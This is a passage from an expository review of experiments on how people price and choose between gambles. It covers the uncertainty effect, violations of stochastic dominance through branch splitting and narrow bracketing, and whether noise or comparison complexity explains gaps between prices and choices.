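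Rydval and colleagues tried to make the gamble nearly impossible to misunderstand. While students in Prague watched, an experimenter put two certificates, one worth twice as much as the other, into a bag and showed how a person would draw one. Other students priced the lesser certificate alone. The table gives average prices as a percentage of the lesser certificate's face value.

| Task | Lottery | Lesser prize alone |
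|---|---|---|
| Gift certificates, hypothetical | 88% | 69% |
| Gift certificates, real money | 84% | 63% |
| Payments due in a year, hypothetical | 79% | 48% |

In all three tasks, people were willing to pay significantly more for the lottery. Moon objects that the experimenters asked for a yes or no to each price on a list, and that Simonsohn had found that such lists make the effect disappear. This is a fair objection to the real-money task, but in the hypothetical tasks the students named their own prices and were still willing to pay more for the lottery. Only 41 people took part in the hypothetical task with gift certificates.

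It is less clear that the bag made the difference. Before using it, Rydval and colleagues gave the original verbal instructions to 32 students, who offered an average of 90% of the lesser certificate's face value, compared with about 32% among the original subjects. Something about the students or the certificates may already have raised the prices.

### Disappointment and the word "lottery"

George Newman and Daniel Mochon, whose experiments Moon reviews, tested whether people pay less for a lottery because they might be disappointed to win a $50 certificate when they could have won $100. Their lottery was between two $50 certificates from different bookshops, so neither prize was better than the other. People would pay about $40 for either certificate but only about $14 for the lottery, so disappointment can't be the reason.

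Another experiment used an offer that did not mention a lottery. Some people priced a coach-class air ticket, and others priced the same ticket in a promotion that would upgrade half of the buyers to first class. The average price was $249 for the plain ticket and $181 for the ticket with a possible upgrade. This is one of the most puzzling results in the dispute, because the description makes it obvious that the buyer gets at least the coach ticket.

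An offer's label still matters a great deal. In *Framing Influences Willingness to Pay but Not Willingness to Accept* (2013), Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein described the same even chance of $50 or $100 in bookshop credit as either a lottery ticket or a gift certificate of uncertain value.

| | Called a lottery ticket | Called a gift certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Average buying price | $25.60 | $42.64 |
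| Average selling price | $50.74 | $49.68 |

The name changed what buyers would pay by $17 and made almost no difference to sellers' prices. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues used both names, and four others such as "raffle" and "coin flip", for a sure $50 certificate as well as an uncertain one. The names associated with risk lowered the price of the sure certificate even though it carried no risk. When the two certificates had the same name, people did not pay less for the uncertain one.

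Yang and colleagues think that buyers are anxious to avoid a bad deal, and that words like "lottery" make them more anxious. Moon points out that fear of overpaying is a reason not to pay more for the lottery than its worst prize, the $50 certificate, is worth, but doesn't explain why buyers pay less, since they can't overpay at that price. The air ticket is also a problem for this explanation, because neither version of that offer has a name associated with risk. Yang and colleagues accept this and conclude that the uncertainty effect has more than one cause.

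### Odd transactions and bargains

Simonsohn later doubted his own explanation. In *When Risk is Weird*, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016) observed that buying a coin flip to get a gift card is strange, whereas buying a gift card isn't. Earlier experiments had therefore introduced risk and strangeness at the same time. To separate them, they made some offers strange but not risky. For example, people could pay to open a locked box and take the $50 card inside, or buy a token to exchange for the card.

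| What people priced | Box, hypothetical | Token, hypothetical | Box, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 card, bought normally | $43.50 | $43.50 | $38.70 |
| $50 card, by box or token | $29.44 | $31.64 | $30.47 |
| $50 or $100 card, by box or token | $25.23 | $37.23 | $39.24 |

Even without risk, the box lowered the price of a $50 card by $14. Adding risk lowered it by another $4, which could be chance. Adding the possibility of a $100 card raised the price slightly with the token and by almost $9 with real money. With real money, the average price for the risky box was about the same as for a card bought normally, so the uncertainty effect did not strictly occur, although people still paid almost nothing extra for an even chance of another $50.

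The table has no row for a risky offer that isn't strange. Mislavsky and Simonsohn explain that they couldn't add one because when people expect risk, as with company shares, the version without risk becomes the strange one. They therefore can't rule out that risk would also lower the price of an ordinary purchase.

If strangeness is the cause, the low prices may not be incoherent. A person who can't see why someone is selling access to a locked box may suspect a catch. If they doubt that they will get a $50 card, the offer they are pricing no longer dominates an ordinary purchase.

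Gao and Jung suggest that people treat a coin flip as a game and try to win it by getting a bargain, whereas they feel that a very low offer for a normal gift card would be unfair to the seller. In one of their experiments, people who priced a coin flip between two cards reported caring more about profit and less about fairness. In another, people split an imaginary $100 between themselves and a charity, so there was no seller to bargain with. They gave $36.78 on average when a coin would choose between two charities, and $28.49 when the money would go to the one they liked less. The effect returned when people priced gift cards that they would then donate. On this account, the price a person names for the coin flip is more like an opening bid, and they might well pay more.

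Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found the effect only when people had to name a price. It did not appear when people rated how much they would enjoy a prize, said how long they would wait for it, or chose between options. This counts against explaining the effect as a general dislike of uncertainty, which should have shown up in the ratings too.

But their result for choices conflicts with the original study and with two surveys in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?* (Ahler and Sood, 2023). Each survey respondent made a hypothetical choice between $25 in cash and one alternative.

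| Alternative to $25 in cash | Took the cash, first survey | Took the cash, second survey |
|---|---|---|
| $50 gift card | 36.5% | 24% |
| Lottery between $50 and $100 cards | 61.5% | 40% |
| Same lottery, with a reminder that the winner gets at least $50 | 44.7% | |
| Gift card whose value depends on a lottery that 50 of every 100 players win at $50 and 50 at $100 | | 21% |

The reminder removed most of the effect, and the remaining difference of eight percentage points could be due to chance. That supports Keren and Willemsen, since a reminder should make no difference to people who already understand. The wording in the last row removed the effect entirely. Ahler and Sood attribute this to its use of whole numbers of people instead of percentages, but it also describes the prize as a gift card instead of a lottery. Yang and colleagues found in their experiments that this change alone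 raised prices.

The result reversed when Ahler and Sood offered real bonuses. They found that 64% of people took 25 cents over a 50-cent gift card, and 48% took it over a card worth either 50 cents or a dollar. This wording also began with a gift card, and the amounts were tiny, so real payment may not be the reason for the reversal.

Several teams have reproduced the uncertainty effect, and it appears most reliably when people name a price for something described as a lottery. A plain dislike of risk is no longer a good explanation, because the effect often disappears when the wording or form of the question changes but the risk stays the same. Confusion, suspicion and bargain-hunting each explain some of the results, and no experiment has yet separated all three.

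### Paying less for more

Two other findings have the same form but depend little on risk. In 2002 the economist John List auctioned sets of baseball cards to collectors. Some bid on ten valuable cards, and others bid on the same ten plus three lesser cards. The larger set drew lower bids, although its owner could throw the extra cards away. When collectors saw both sets together, they bid more for the larger one. They seem to have judged a set on its own by the average quality of its cards, much as people may average a $24 prize with a $96 one when they should add it.

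The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that a gamble can become more attractive when it gets slightly worse. One group rated a gamble that offered a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise paid nothing. Another group rated the same gamble with a five-cent loss instead of nothing. The loss makes the gamble worth about four cents less on average, but on a scale from 0 to 20 the mean rating was 14.9 with the loss and 9.4 without it. Slovic's explanation is that people have little sense of how good $9 is until they can compare it with something, and it looks excellent next to a five-cent loss.

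Mellers and colleagues found no such benefit from a loss of $5.40, perhaps because a loss of that size is too unpleasant to make the other prize look better. Their subjects also gave prices in dollars, whereas Slovic's gave ratings.

### From two averages to one person's preferences

Ratings from different people are hard to compare because each person decides what the scale means. Birnbaum made this point in 1999 by asking one group how large the number 9 is and another group how large 221 is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was about 5 for 9 and about 3 for 221, presumably because people compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with numbers in the hundreds. Similarly, someone who gives the gamble with a five-cent loss a rating of 15 may mean that it is good for a gamble where one can lose, and can still prefer the gamble without the loss.

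This objection is weaker for prices, since $20 is the same amount of money in both groups. It is also weaker for choices. When Slovic and his colleagues had people choose between the $9 gamble and a sure $2, adding the five-cent loss raised the share who took the gamble from about a third to about three-fifths. But people may still interpret a question about price differently. If those who price the certificate state the most they would pay, and those who price the lottery state what would be a good bargain, the averages measure different things.

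Suppose that they do measure the same thing. Random assignment then permits a conclusion about individuals, even though each person answered only one question. For example, suppose that 70% of the lottery group would pay $25 or less, compared with 30% of the certificate group. Because chance alone decided who joined which group, about 70% of all the subjects would pay $25 or less for the lottery, and only about 30% would pay that little for the certificate. At least 40% must therefore be people who would pay $25 or less for the lottery and more than $25 for the certificate. In general, if *L*(*x*) and *C*(*x*) are the shares who would pay *x* or less for the lottery and the certificate,

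share who would price the lottery lower ≥ *L*(*x*) − *C*(*x*), for every *x*

The largest difference gives the best estimate of the minimum share of people who would show the uncertainty effect. Simonsohn put this minimum at 62%. Yang and colleagues put it between 34% and 58% when only the uncertain certificate had a name associated with risk, and between 1% and 16% when both certificates had the same name.

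The same reasoning applies to choices. In Ahler and Sood's first survey, 61.5% took $25 over the lottery and 36.5% took it over the gift card, so about 25% or more would take the card over the cash but the cash over the lottery. If those people would also choose the lottery over the card, their preferences form a cycle:

lottery ≻ gift card ≻ $25 ≻ lottery

But each person in the survey gave at most one of the answers that make up this cycle, unlike the students who priced both G24 and G0.

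That makes no difference if preferences are dispositions to choose, which people have whether or not anyone asks. If preferences are judgments, a person may have had no view about the lottery until the question prompted one, and a different question would have prompted a different view. That person would be easily influenced, but would never have held two conflicting preferences at once.

Stronger evidence comes from having the same people price both the lottery and its prizes. Rydval and colleagues describe an online experiment by Doron Sonsino in which people bid for three gifts, including a weekend away and a gourmet dinner, and then for lotteries between pairs of them. In almost 12% of cases they bid less for a lottery than for either of its prizes, and 27% of people did this at least once. They bid more for a lottery than for either prize in only 0.75% of cases, so errors equally likely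 to raise or lower a bid would not easily explain the pattern. Rydval and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the long description of the draw, but those who understood it contradicted earlier bids that they could see as they bid for the lotteries.

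## When people choose the dominated gamble directly

In a direct choice between G24 and G0, only 5 of 72 people took G0, because it is easy to see that $24 is better than nothing when the two gambles are shown together. When dominance is harder to spot, people often choose the worse gamble. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) showed this in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* with two lotteries that they described in two ways. In each lottery, the colour of a marble drawn from a box decides what a person wins or loses.

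| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse lottery | 90%: $0 | 6%: +$45 | 1%: +$30 | 1%: −$15 | 2%: −$15 |
| Better lottery | 90%: $0 | 6%: +$45 | 1%: +$45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |

All 88 people who saw this version chose the better lottery. For another 124 people, Tversky and Kahneman combined the colours that paid the same amount.

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
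|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse lottery | 90%: $0 | 6%: +$45 | 1%: +$30 | 3%: −$15 |
| Better lottery | 90%: $0 | 7%: +$45 | 1%: −$10 | 2%: −$15 |

The prizes and their chances are the same as before. But 58% of these people chose the worse lottery, even though they knew that one in ten of them would play for real money. A green marble now wins $30 in the worse lottery and loses $10 in the better one, which hides the dominance. The worse lottery also lists two ways to win and one way to lose, while the better lottery lists one way to win and two ways to lose.

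Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, raises two doubts about this result. With 124 people, 58% is not reliably more than half, so the second version may have confused people into guessing. The two versions also use the colours differently and divide up the chances differently, and either difference could have caused the change.

### Splitting a branch in two

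A better test uses a recipe that Birnbaum derived from configural-weight theory. The recipe starts with a gamble that has a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Each line in a gamble's description, which gives a prize and its probability, is called a branch.

- To make a worse gamble, split the 90% branch into 85% and 5%, and lower the prize on the 5% branch from $96 to $90.
- To make a better gamble, split the 10% branch into two 5% branches, and raise the prize on one of them from $12 to $14.

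| | Branches |
|---|---|
| Better gamble | 90%: $96; 5%: $14; 5%: $12 |
| Worse gamble | 85%: $96; 5%: $90; 10%: $12 |

The better gamble dominates the original one, which dominates the worse gamble. The 2016 pricing experiment used the same pair, and students put a higher average price on the worse gamble.

Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, gave 100 students this choice and three others like it, mixed in with many unrelated choices. In this pair 73% chose the worse gamble, and in the others 61%, 73% and 73% did. Guessing can't explain these figures, because if everyone had guessed, about 6 students would have chosen the worse gamble all four times, and 41 did. The students also said how much they would pay to get the gamble they preferred instead of the other one. Counting offers for the better gamble as negative, they offered an average of $7.98 for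 the worse one. The same students violated dominance only 4% of the time in 12 choices with transparent dominance, where one gamble had a larger prize or a higher chance of the better prize.

Three assumptions together rule out choosing the worse gamble. The first is transitivity, and the second is that raising a prize makes a gamble better. The third is coalescing, which means that a 10% chance of $12 listed on one line is equivalent to two 5% chances of $12 listed on separate lines. To test whether coalescing is the assumption that fails, Birnbaum split the gambles again until their branches matched.

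| | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| Worse gamble | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

Neither gamble has changed, but the better one now visibly pays at least as much in every column. In four studies, Birnbaum gave each of 3,440 people both forms of this choice and of a similar one. On average, they violated dominance 64.3% of the time with three branches and 12.2% with four.

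He explains the difference with a version of configural-weight theory in which every branch gets some weight of its own, small probabilities get more than their share, and better prizes lose part of their weight to worse ones. With weights based on earlier experiments and utility equal to dollars, the three-branch gambles have these values:

better gamble: .395 × 96 + .276 × 14 + .328 × 12 = about $46

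worse gamble: .367 × 96 + .260 × 90 + .373 × 12 = about $63

The two small prizes in the better gamble together get about 60% of the weight, although their combined probability is only 10%. In the worse gamble, a single small prize with the same probability gets 37%. Once the branches are split to match, both gambles have the same four weights, so the one with the larger prizes must have the higher value. Its value in the model is about $53, against $51 for the worse gamble. Rank-dependent theories can't explain the reversal, because in those theories splitting a branch never changes its total weight. Birnbaum published his prediction before anyone ran the experiment.

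### Does a clearer display help?

Other researchers suggested that people would see the dominance if the display made the odds easier to grasp. Birnbaum tried several displays. For the pair above, these percentages of people chose the worse gamble:

| How the display showed the odds | Three branches | Four matching branches |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal probabilities | 63% | 13% |
| Pie charts | 66% | 12% |
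| Numbers of tickets out of 100 | 71% | 6% |
| A list of 20 equally likely prizes | 61% | 9% |
| The chance of winning each amount or more | 80% | 18% |

With the list of 20 prizes, people could have crossed out the prizes both gambles shared and compared the rest without any arithmetic, but most still chose the worse gamble. The last display nearly states the definition of stochastic dominance, yet it produced the most violations. This may be because one line puts the worse gamble's 90% chance of $90 or more opposite the better gamble's 95% chance of $14 or more, which makes the worse gamble look much better on that line.

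Education may reduce this error a little. In an earlier online sample that Birnbaum recruited to include highly educated people, 58% chose the worse gamble in this pair, compared with 73% of undergraduates in a laboratory.

Tversky and Kahneman's versions differed in two ways, and one of the four studies also tested these differences separately. Some choices used the same marble colours for both gambles, which encourages people to compare them colour by colour, and others used different colours.

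| Percentage of choices that violated dominance | Three branches | Four matching branches |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

The colours made almost no difference. The misleading green marble was therefore probably not why people chose the dominated lottery in 1986, although Tversky and Kahneman's lotteries included losses and Birnbaum's did not.

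### Choosing to avoid regret

People might also choose a dominated option because of how its prizes line up with those of the alternative. Suppose a single draw determines how many dollars each of these options pays.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Option B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of paying 30, but A has a 62% chance of paying at least 9 and B has only a 58% chance. A therefore stochastically dominates B, though it doesn't pay at least as much as B in every state. In the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid 30. If regret grows with the square of the amount missed, the average regret is about 195 for choosing A and 122 for choosing B. Regret theory predicts that people who care enough about avoiding regret will choose B.

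The evidence that regret leads people to violate dominance is weak. Birnbaum notes that Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported high rates of violation in 1992, but none significantly above 50%, so some of their subjects may have been confused and guessed. Branch splitting also predicts that people will choose B. A's worst prize takes up two columns, as does B's middle prize, so the table makes A look worse and B look better. If people treat each column as a branch, Birnbaum's model, with the same settings as before, gives A a value of about 5.0 and B a value of about 6.4 without assuming any regret. Starmer and Sugden suggested in 1993 that splitting might account for earlier findings that seemed to show regret.

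Birnbaum also describes a 1999 study by Adele Diederich and Jerome Busemeyer that varied how the two gambles' prizes lined up across events. People rarely violated dominance when the better gamble paid at least as much under every event. They violated it more often when the better gamble paid less under some events, though never more than half the time. Regret would produce this pattern, but statewise dominance is also easier to see, which would have the same effect. A cleaner test would keep all four columns but give A and B separate draws. Regret would then lead people towards A, as it does towards any dominant gamble when the draws are independent, while splitting would still lead them towards B.

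### Two decisions that combine badly

A person can also end up with a dominated gamble without ever choosing a dominated option. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both.

| | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gain $240 (84% chose this) | 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%) |
| Losses | Lose $750 (13%) | 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%) |

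Most people (73%) took both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When people saw the combined gambles, they always chose the better one.

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in London, with the original amounts divided by 100 and stated in pounds. They also varied the stakes and the presentation.

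| Presentation | People | Chose the dominated combination |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, same sums, imaginary | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, imaginary sums of up to £1,000 | 48 | 54% |
| One choice among the four combinations, real money | 45 | 0% |

Economists call the habit of evaluating each decision by itself "narrow bracketing." A survey of the general US population used the original sums in dollars but paid nobody. In that survey, combining the decisions reduced violations from 66% to 6%.

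Combining another pair of decisions from the survey helped much less. The dominated combination gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or getting nothing, and the better one gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. About half of people chose the dominated combination when they made two decisions, and 29% still chose it when they saw all four combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. The two gambles resemble G0 and G24, which also differ only in whether a small prize replaces zero, but hardly anyone chose G0.

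Narrow bracketing can cause violations even in people who do not treat gains and losses differently. In the original example, the risky loss is the same gamble as the risky gain with $1,000 subtracted from each outcome. People who take the sure $240 give up $10 of expected value to avoid risk. In the other decision, they could have avoided the same amount of risk without giving up any, but most declined. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and $10 more.

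Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a trap like this exists for any narrow bracketer whose risk premium for some gamble changes when the same sum is added to all its prizes. (The risk premium is the amount of expected value that a person would give up to avoid the gamble.) Among expected-utility maximisers, the only ones who escape are those with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility is either linear or exponential, as in

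*u*(*x*) = −e^(−*rx*)

Adding a sum *k* to every prize multiplies all these utilities by e^(−*rk*), so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly *k* and the risk premium stays the same.

Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, extend the analysis to people who sort several sources of income into groups, such as wages in one and investments in another. In their model, a person works out the certainty equivalent (CE) of the total income in each group and adds up the results:

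value = CE(group 1) + CE(group 2) + …

They prove that such a person respects dominance in every case only if their preferences match those of someone who puts all income into one group. For example, suppose one investment pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. Together they are certain to pay $100. But a cautious person who evaluates them separately might value each at $45, or $90 in total, and so prefer a sure $95 to the pair.

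If the sources of income are independent, a person who divides them into several groups can still respect dominance only if they have the same constant absolute risk aversion in every group. Ke and Zhang also show that a person with broader groups respects dominance in more cases. For example, a person who considers their investments together but ignores their wages avoids some dominated combinations and not others.

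### How common are dominated choices?

The experiments described so far used choices designed to produce violations. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) measures how often people choose dominated options in ordinary tasks used to assess attitudes to risk. The data come from 140 students, who in most of their choices divided a budget between two assets that pay off in different states.

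Suppose the two states are equally likely, one asset costs $0.40 a unit and the other $0.60, and a student has $12. Buying 7.5 units of the cheaper asset and 15 of the more expensive one costs the full $12. Swapping the quantities gives the same odds of the same payoffs for $10.50, leaving $1.50 to buy more. The original purchase is therefore dominated, whatever the student's attitude to risk. Williams proves that a purchase is dominated exactly when the student buys less of the asset that is either cheaper and at least as likely to pay, or the same price and more likely to pay.

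| Task | Dominated choices | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a point on a budget line | 13% | 39% |
| Buy assets with sliders, with the option to keep cash | 10% | 39% |
| Buy assets with sliders, without that option | 11% | 39% |
| Six choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, as text | 8% | 90% |
| The same six choices, as points on budget lines | 15% | 90% |

In the last two tasks, a violation means switching between the safer and riskier gambles more than once down the list, so the rates are per list, not per choice. In the other three, fewer than 1% of choices were what Williams counts as major violations. Most violations on the budget line were within a few dozen pixels of an undominated choice. Many of these students probably knew roughly what they wanted and clicked slightly off target, which is very different from the firm preference for the worse gamble in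 Birnbaum's experiments.

Larger collections of choices also contain many violations. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, report violations on 14% of the menus in a set of about 13,000 randomly generated choices between lotteries. This is a share of menus, not a measure of how many people made the mistake on each one. Splitting seems unlikely to be the main cause. When Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-branch gambles, his model predicted a violation in fewer than 2 of every 10,000. The two sets of gambles are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that carelessness or some other difficulty caused most of the violations.

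### Could these choices be genuine preferences?

Someone who prefers the worse gamble when the two are shown with three branches, and the better one when they are shown with four, would have to care about how the page divides identical odds of identical prizes. It is hard to see this as a preference between gambles, because the layout doesn't affect what the person receives. Tversky and Kahneman compare the mistake to an optical illusion in which one line looks longer than another until a frame around them reveals that it is shorter. People who take a dominated gamble because they can't see the dominance have misjudged the options, as have people who misclick on a budget line.

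Regret is different, because how the prizes line up affects what a person will later know they missed. In the example with options A and B, someone could notice that A has the better odds and still want B to avoid regret. If the regret counts as part of the outcome, they do not violate dominance. So a person could genuinely prefer B, but choosing it would not be enough to show that they did, since someone who had never thought about regret could choose B because of the splitting.

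When two decisions are presented separately, a person can sincerely want a sure gain in one and a gamble to avoid a loss in the other, without wanting the combination. They could stand by both choices if the money went to different places, for example if they had promised any gains to a friend but had to pay the losses themselves. The people in Rabin and Weizsäcker's paid experiment had no such reason, because each person's gains and losses were combined into a single payment to that person. Nobody who saw the combinations chose the dominated one.

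## Whether noise or complexity explains the gap between prices and choices

People who take G24 over G0 but price G0 higher show an unusual version of the classic preference reversal. In the classic version, people choose a likely win, such as an 80% chance of $6, but put a higher price on a long shot, such as a 5% chance of $96. Far fewer people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the likely win. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the classic version in 1971, and David Grether and Charles Plott made it well known among economists in 1979.

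In the trading experiment with 175 people, 49 sellers made the usual reversal in the first round and 10 made the opposite one. Leaving ties aside, 39 more people chose the likely win than priced it higher, a gap of 22% of the group. People therefore look more cautious in their choices than in their prices.

Many psychologists conclude that people have no stable preferences between such gambles and construct them when asked. Some economists think that people do have stable preferences, but that one of the two procedures measures them badly. But people also make random errors, which could produce a gap between prices and choices even if neither procedure is biased.

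### How often random error can violate dominance

Random error is easiest to test when one gamble is clearly better. Suppose that everyone's certainty equivalent for G24, *c*₂₄, is higher than their certainty equivalent for G0, *c*₀, and that each price they state includes an error:

price of G24 = *c*₂₄ + *e*₂₄

price of G0 = *c*₀ + *e*₀

A pricing violation occurs when *e*₀ − *e*₂₄ is larger than *c*₂₄ − *c*₀. If the errors are independent, symmetric noise, their difference is also symmetric. An error difference large enough to put G0 ahead is then no more likely than an equally large one in G24's favor. So nobody should violate dominance more often than they respect it, however large their errors are, and so neither should any group of people.

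The limit also holds under some weaker assumptions. If the errors in the two prices are independent and come from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric even when each error is lopsided, so a general habit of bidding low makes no difference. The limit holds too if people's tastes vary from moment to moment. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) distinguishes models that add an error to each gamble's overall value from models in which the utility function itself varies. An added error can make someone choose G0 by accident, but a change in the utility function can't, because every utility function that rises with money ranks G24 above G0. Varying utility can still cause a pricing violation if someone feels cautious when pricing G24 and bold when pricing G0, but the reverse is just as likely and favours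 G24.

Errors that depend on each other can break the limit. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that a similar test, which compares pairs of valuations, can give almost any result for an expected-utility maximiser if the errors are correlated in the right way, even when each is symmetric with an average of zero. For example, suppose that these three cases are equally likely:

| | Error in the price of G24 | Error in the price of G0 |
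|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −$5 | $0 |
| Case 2 | $0 | +$5 |
| Case 3 | +$5 | −$5 |

The error for G0 is $5 higher than the error for G24 in two cases and $10 lower in the third. Someone who valued G24 at $1 more than G0 would therefore violate dominance two-thirds of the time. People have no obvious reason to make errors with this pattern when they price the two gambles separately, among dozens of others.

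In the first of Mellers and colleagues' 1992 experiments, about 31 of 58 people (54%) violated dominance and 16 (28%) respected it. If violations and correct rankings were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so this is only modest evidence against symmetric noise alone. The evidence is clearer in Birnbaum's 2016 experiment with three-prize gambles, where 51 of 66 students priced the dominated gambles higher on average. That would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

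The fifth of the 1992 experiments, in which 304 people priced only 20 gambles, differs in that symmetric noise could explain its result. About 94 people violated dominance and 137 respected it. If G24 was worth $1.20 more than G0 to everyone, the difference in expected value, then fairly small errors would produce this split, normally distributed with a standard deviation of about $3.60 in each price. But it is also possible that some people reliably overprice G0 while others reliably rank the gambles correctly. With only one price per gamble from each person, we can't distinguish these explanations.

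### Stable preferences behind inconsistent answers

In the classic reversal, neither answer is wrong in itself, so random error can explain much more. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) ask in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* what a gap between prices and choices shows if people have stable preferences but choose and price with different amounts of error.

Suppose a gamble is worth $40 to someone whose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10 when choosing and $5 when pricing. The table shows how often this person would favour a sure sum over the gamble.

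| Sure sum | Chooses the sum over the gamble | Prices the gamble below the sum |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 31% | 16% |
| $45 | 69% | 84% |

Someone who values a gamble at $40 can look more cautious in choices than in prices when the alternative is a sure $35, and less cautious when it is a sure $45. Prices and choices would match if both had the same errors, but there is no reason to expect that. Symmetric noise implies only that if a person chooses the safer option more than half the time, their prices should also favour it at least half the time, and likewise for the riskier option.

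A group need not meet this condition even if every member does. Suppose half of a group always choose the safer option but are equally likely to price either one higher. The other half choose at random but always price the riskier option higher. Then 75% of the group's choices but only 25% of its prices favour the safer option. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the set of all combinations that a model permits its attainable set. They worked out this set under several assumptions and compared it with the results of 323 experiments from earlier research on prices and choices, and 424 experiments from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

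The table shows the percentage of experiments whose results differ significantly from what each version of the model permits.

| Assumptions, in addition to stable preferences | Earlier research | Recent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise in choices and valuations | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise | 3% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise that is independent of people's preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| As above, with preferences spread symmetrically around the average | 20% | 12% |

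Even under the last set of assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences. This undermines the usual argument from preference reversals, in which any reliable gap between prices and choices counts as evidence that preferences are unstable. But the result is only weak evidence for stability, because the attainable set in the last row covers half of all possible combinations, so many experiments would fall inside it even if preferences did change with the task.

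A more demanding test links each person's choice to their own valuation. The recent studies allow this test in 84 groups of experiments, each with one valuation task and several alternatives to the gamble. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that both preferences and errors are normally distributed, then estimated the average preference in choices and in valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of the groups by one method and 82% by another.

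The differences between prices and choices had no consistent direction. People tended to be more cautious in choices when they compared a sure sum with a two-prize gamble, and more cautious in valuations when they compared a sure sum with a three-prize gamble. When both options were two-prize gambles, neither task made people reliably more cautious. The familiar finding that people look bolder when they price gambles may therefore depend on which gambles experimenters used. Some of the rejections could also come from assuming normal distributions, because the valuations are skewed, with a median $2.77 above the average.

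O'Donoghue and colleagues' model can't test dominance, because it assumes that everyone's underlying values respect it. But this assumption makes the model's prediction for G24 and G0 much more precise. In the model, everyone must prefer G24, so the group has to meet the consistency condition. Leaving ties aside, at least half should choose G24, and at least half should price it higher. In several pricing experiments, most people did not price the better gamble higher.

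Nothing suggests that stating a price is especially error-prone, so the usual explanation that the prices are errors is also weak. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that, if preferences are stable, choices are noisier than valuations. People choose correctly between G24 and G0 because that comparison is easy, not because they are always more careful when choosing.

### Why some gambles are hard to compare with money

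Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, suggest why errors in prices could have a direction. They argue that two options are hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other. In their measure, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value between the options divided by how dissimilar they are. For gambles with utility equal to dollars, one can measure dissimilarity by listing each gamble's prizes from best to worst and adding up the absolute differences, weighted by probability.

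Shubatt and Yang give an example with three options: a 25% chance of $27 (otherwise $3), a sure $9, and a 20% chance of $20 (otherwise $3.20). The first two each have an expected value of $9, $2.44 more than the third.

| Compared with a 20% chance of $20, otherwise $3.20 | Difference in value | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $27, otherwise $3 | $2.44 | $2.74 | .89 |
| Sure $9 | $2.44 | $6.84 | .36 |

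The first comparison is easier because the better gamble has a larger top prize, a higher chance of winning it and almost the same consolation prize. The sure $9 is much better than $3.20 but much worse than $20, so a person has to weigh that advantage against that disadvantage. When one gamble stochastically dominates another, it has no disadvantage to weigh, and the ratio is 1, the highest possible value.

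Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that when two options are harder to compare, people make more mistakes in choosing between them but are not biased towards either one. When pricing a gamble, however, a person who is unsure how it compares with a range of possible prices will tend towards the middle of the range. The harder the gamble is to compare with money, the further its price moves towards the middle.

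This explains the classic reversal without unstable preferences. Compared with a sure $4, the likely win (an 80% chance of $6) has a dissimilarity of $2.40 and the long shot (a 5% chance of $96) has one of $8.40, although both gambles are worth $0.80 more than the $4 on average. People are therefore less sure what the long shot is worth in money. Its value is near the bottom of the range, so when their answers move towards the middle, its price rises. Someone who slightly prefers the likely win can then choose it and still price the long shot higher.

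To test this, Shubatt and Yang asked people to state what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as each gamble, rather than what sum of money. Long shots are easier to compare with chances of a prize than with sure sums. With this change, the overall difference between valuations and choices disappeared. This is good evidence that the difficulty of pricing contributes to the classic reversal, because a general attraction to long shots should have affected both kinds of valuation. In separate experiments on direct choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their earlier answer on the hardest kind of comparison than on the easiest.

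But the same theory predicts the wrong result for G24 and G0. The table compares each with a sure $80, again assuming that utility equals dollars.

| | Advantage over $80 | Disadvantage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| G24 | .95 × $16 = $15.20 | .05 × $56 = $2.80 | .69 |
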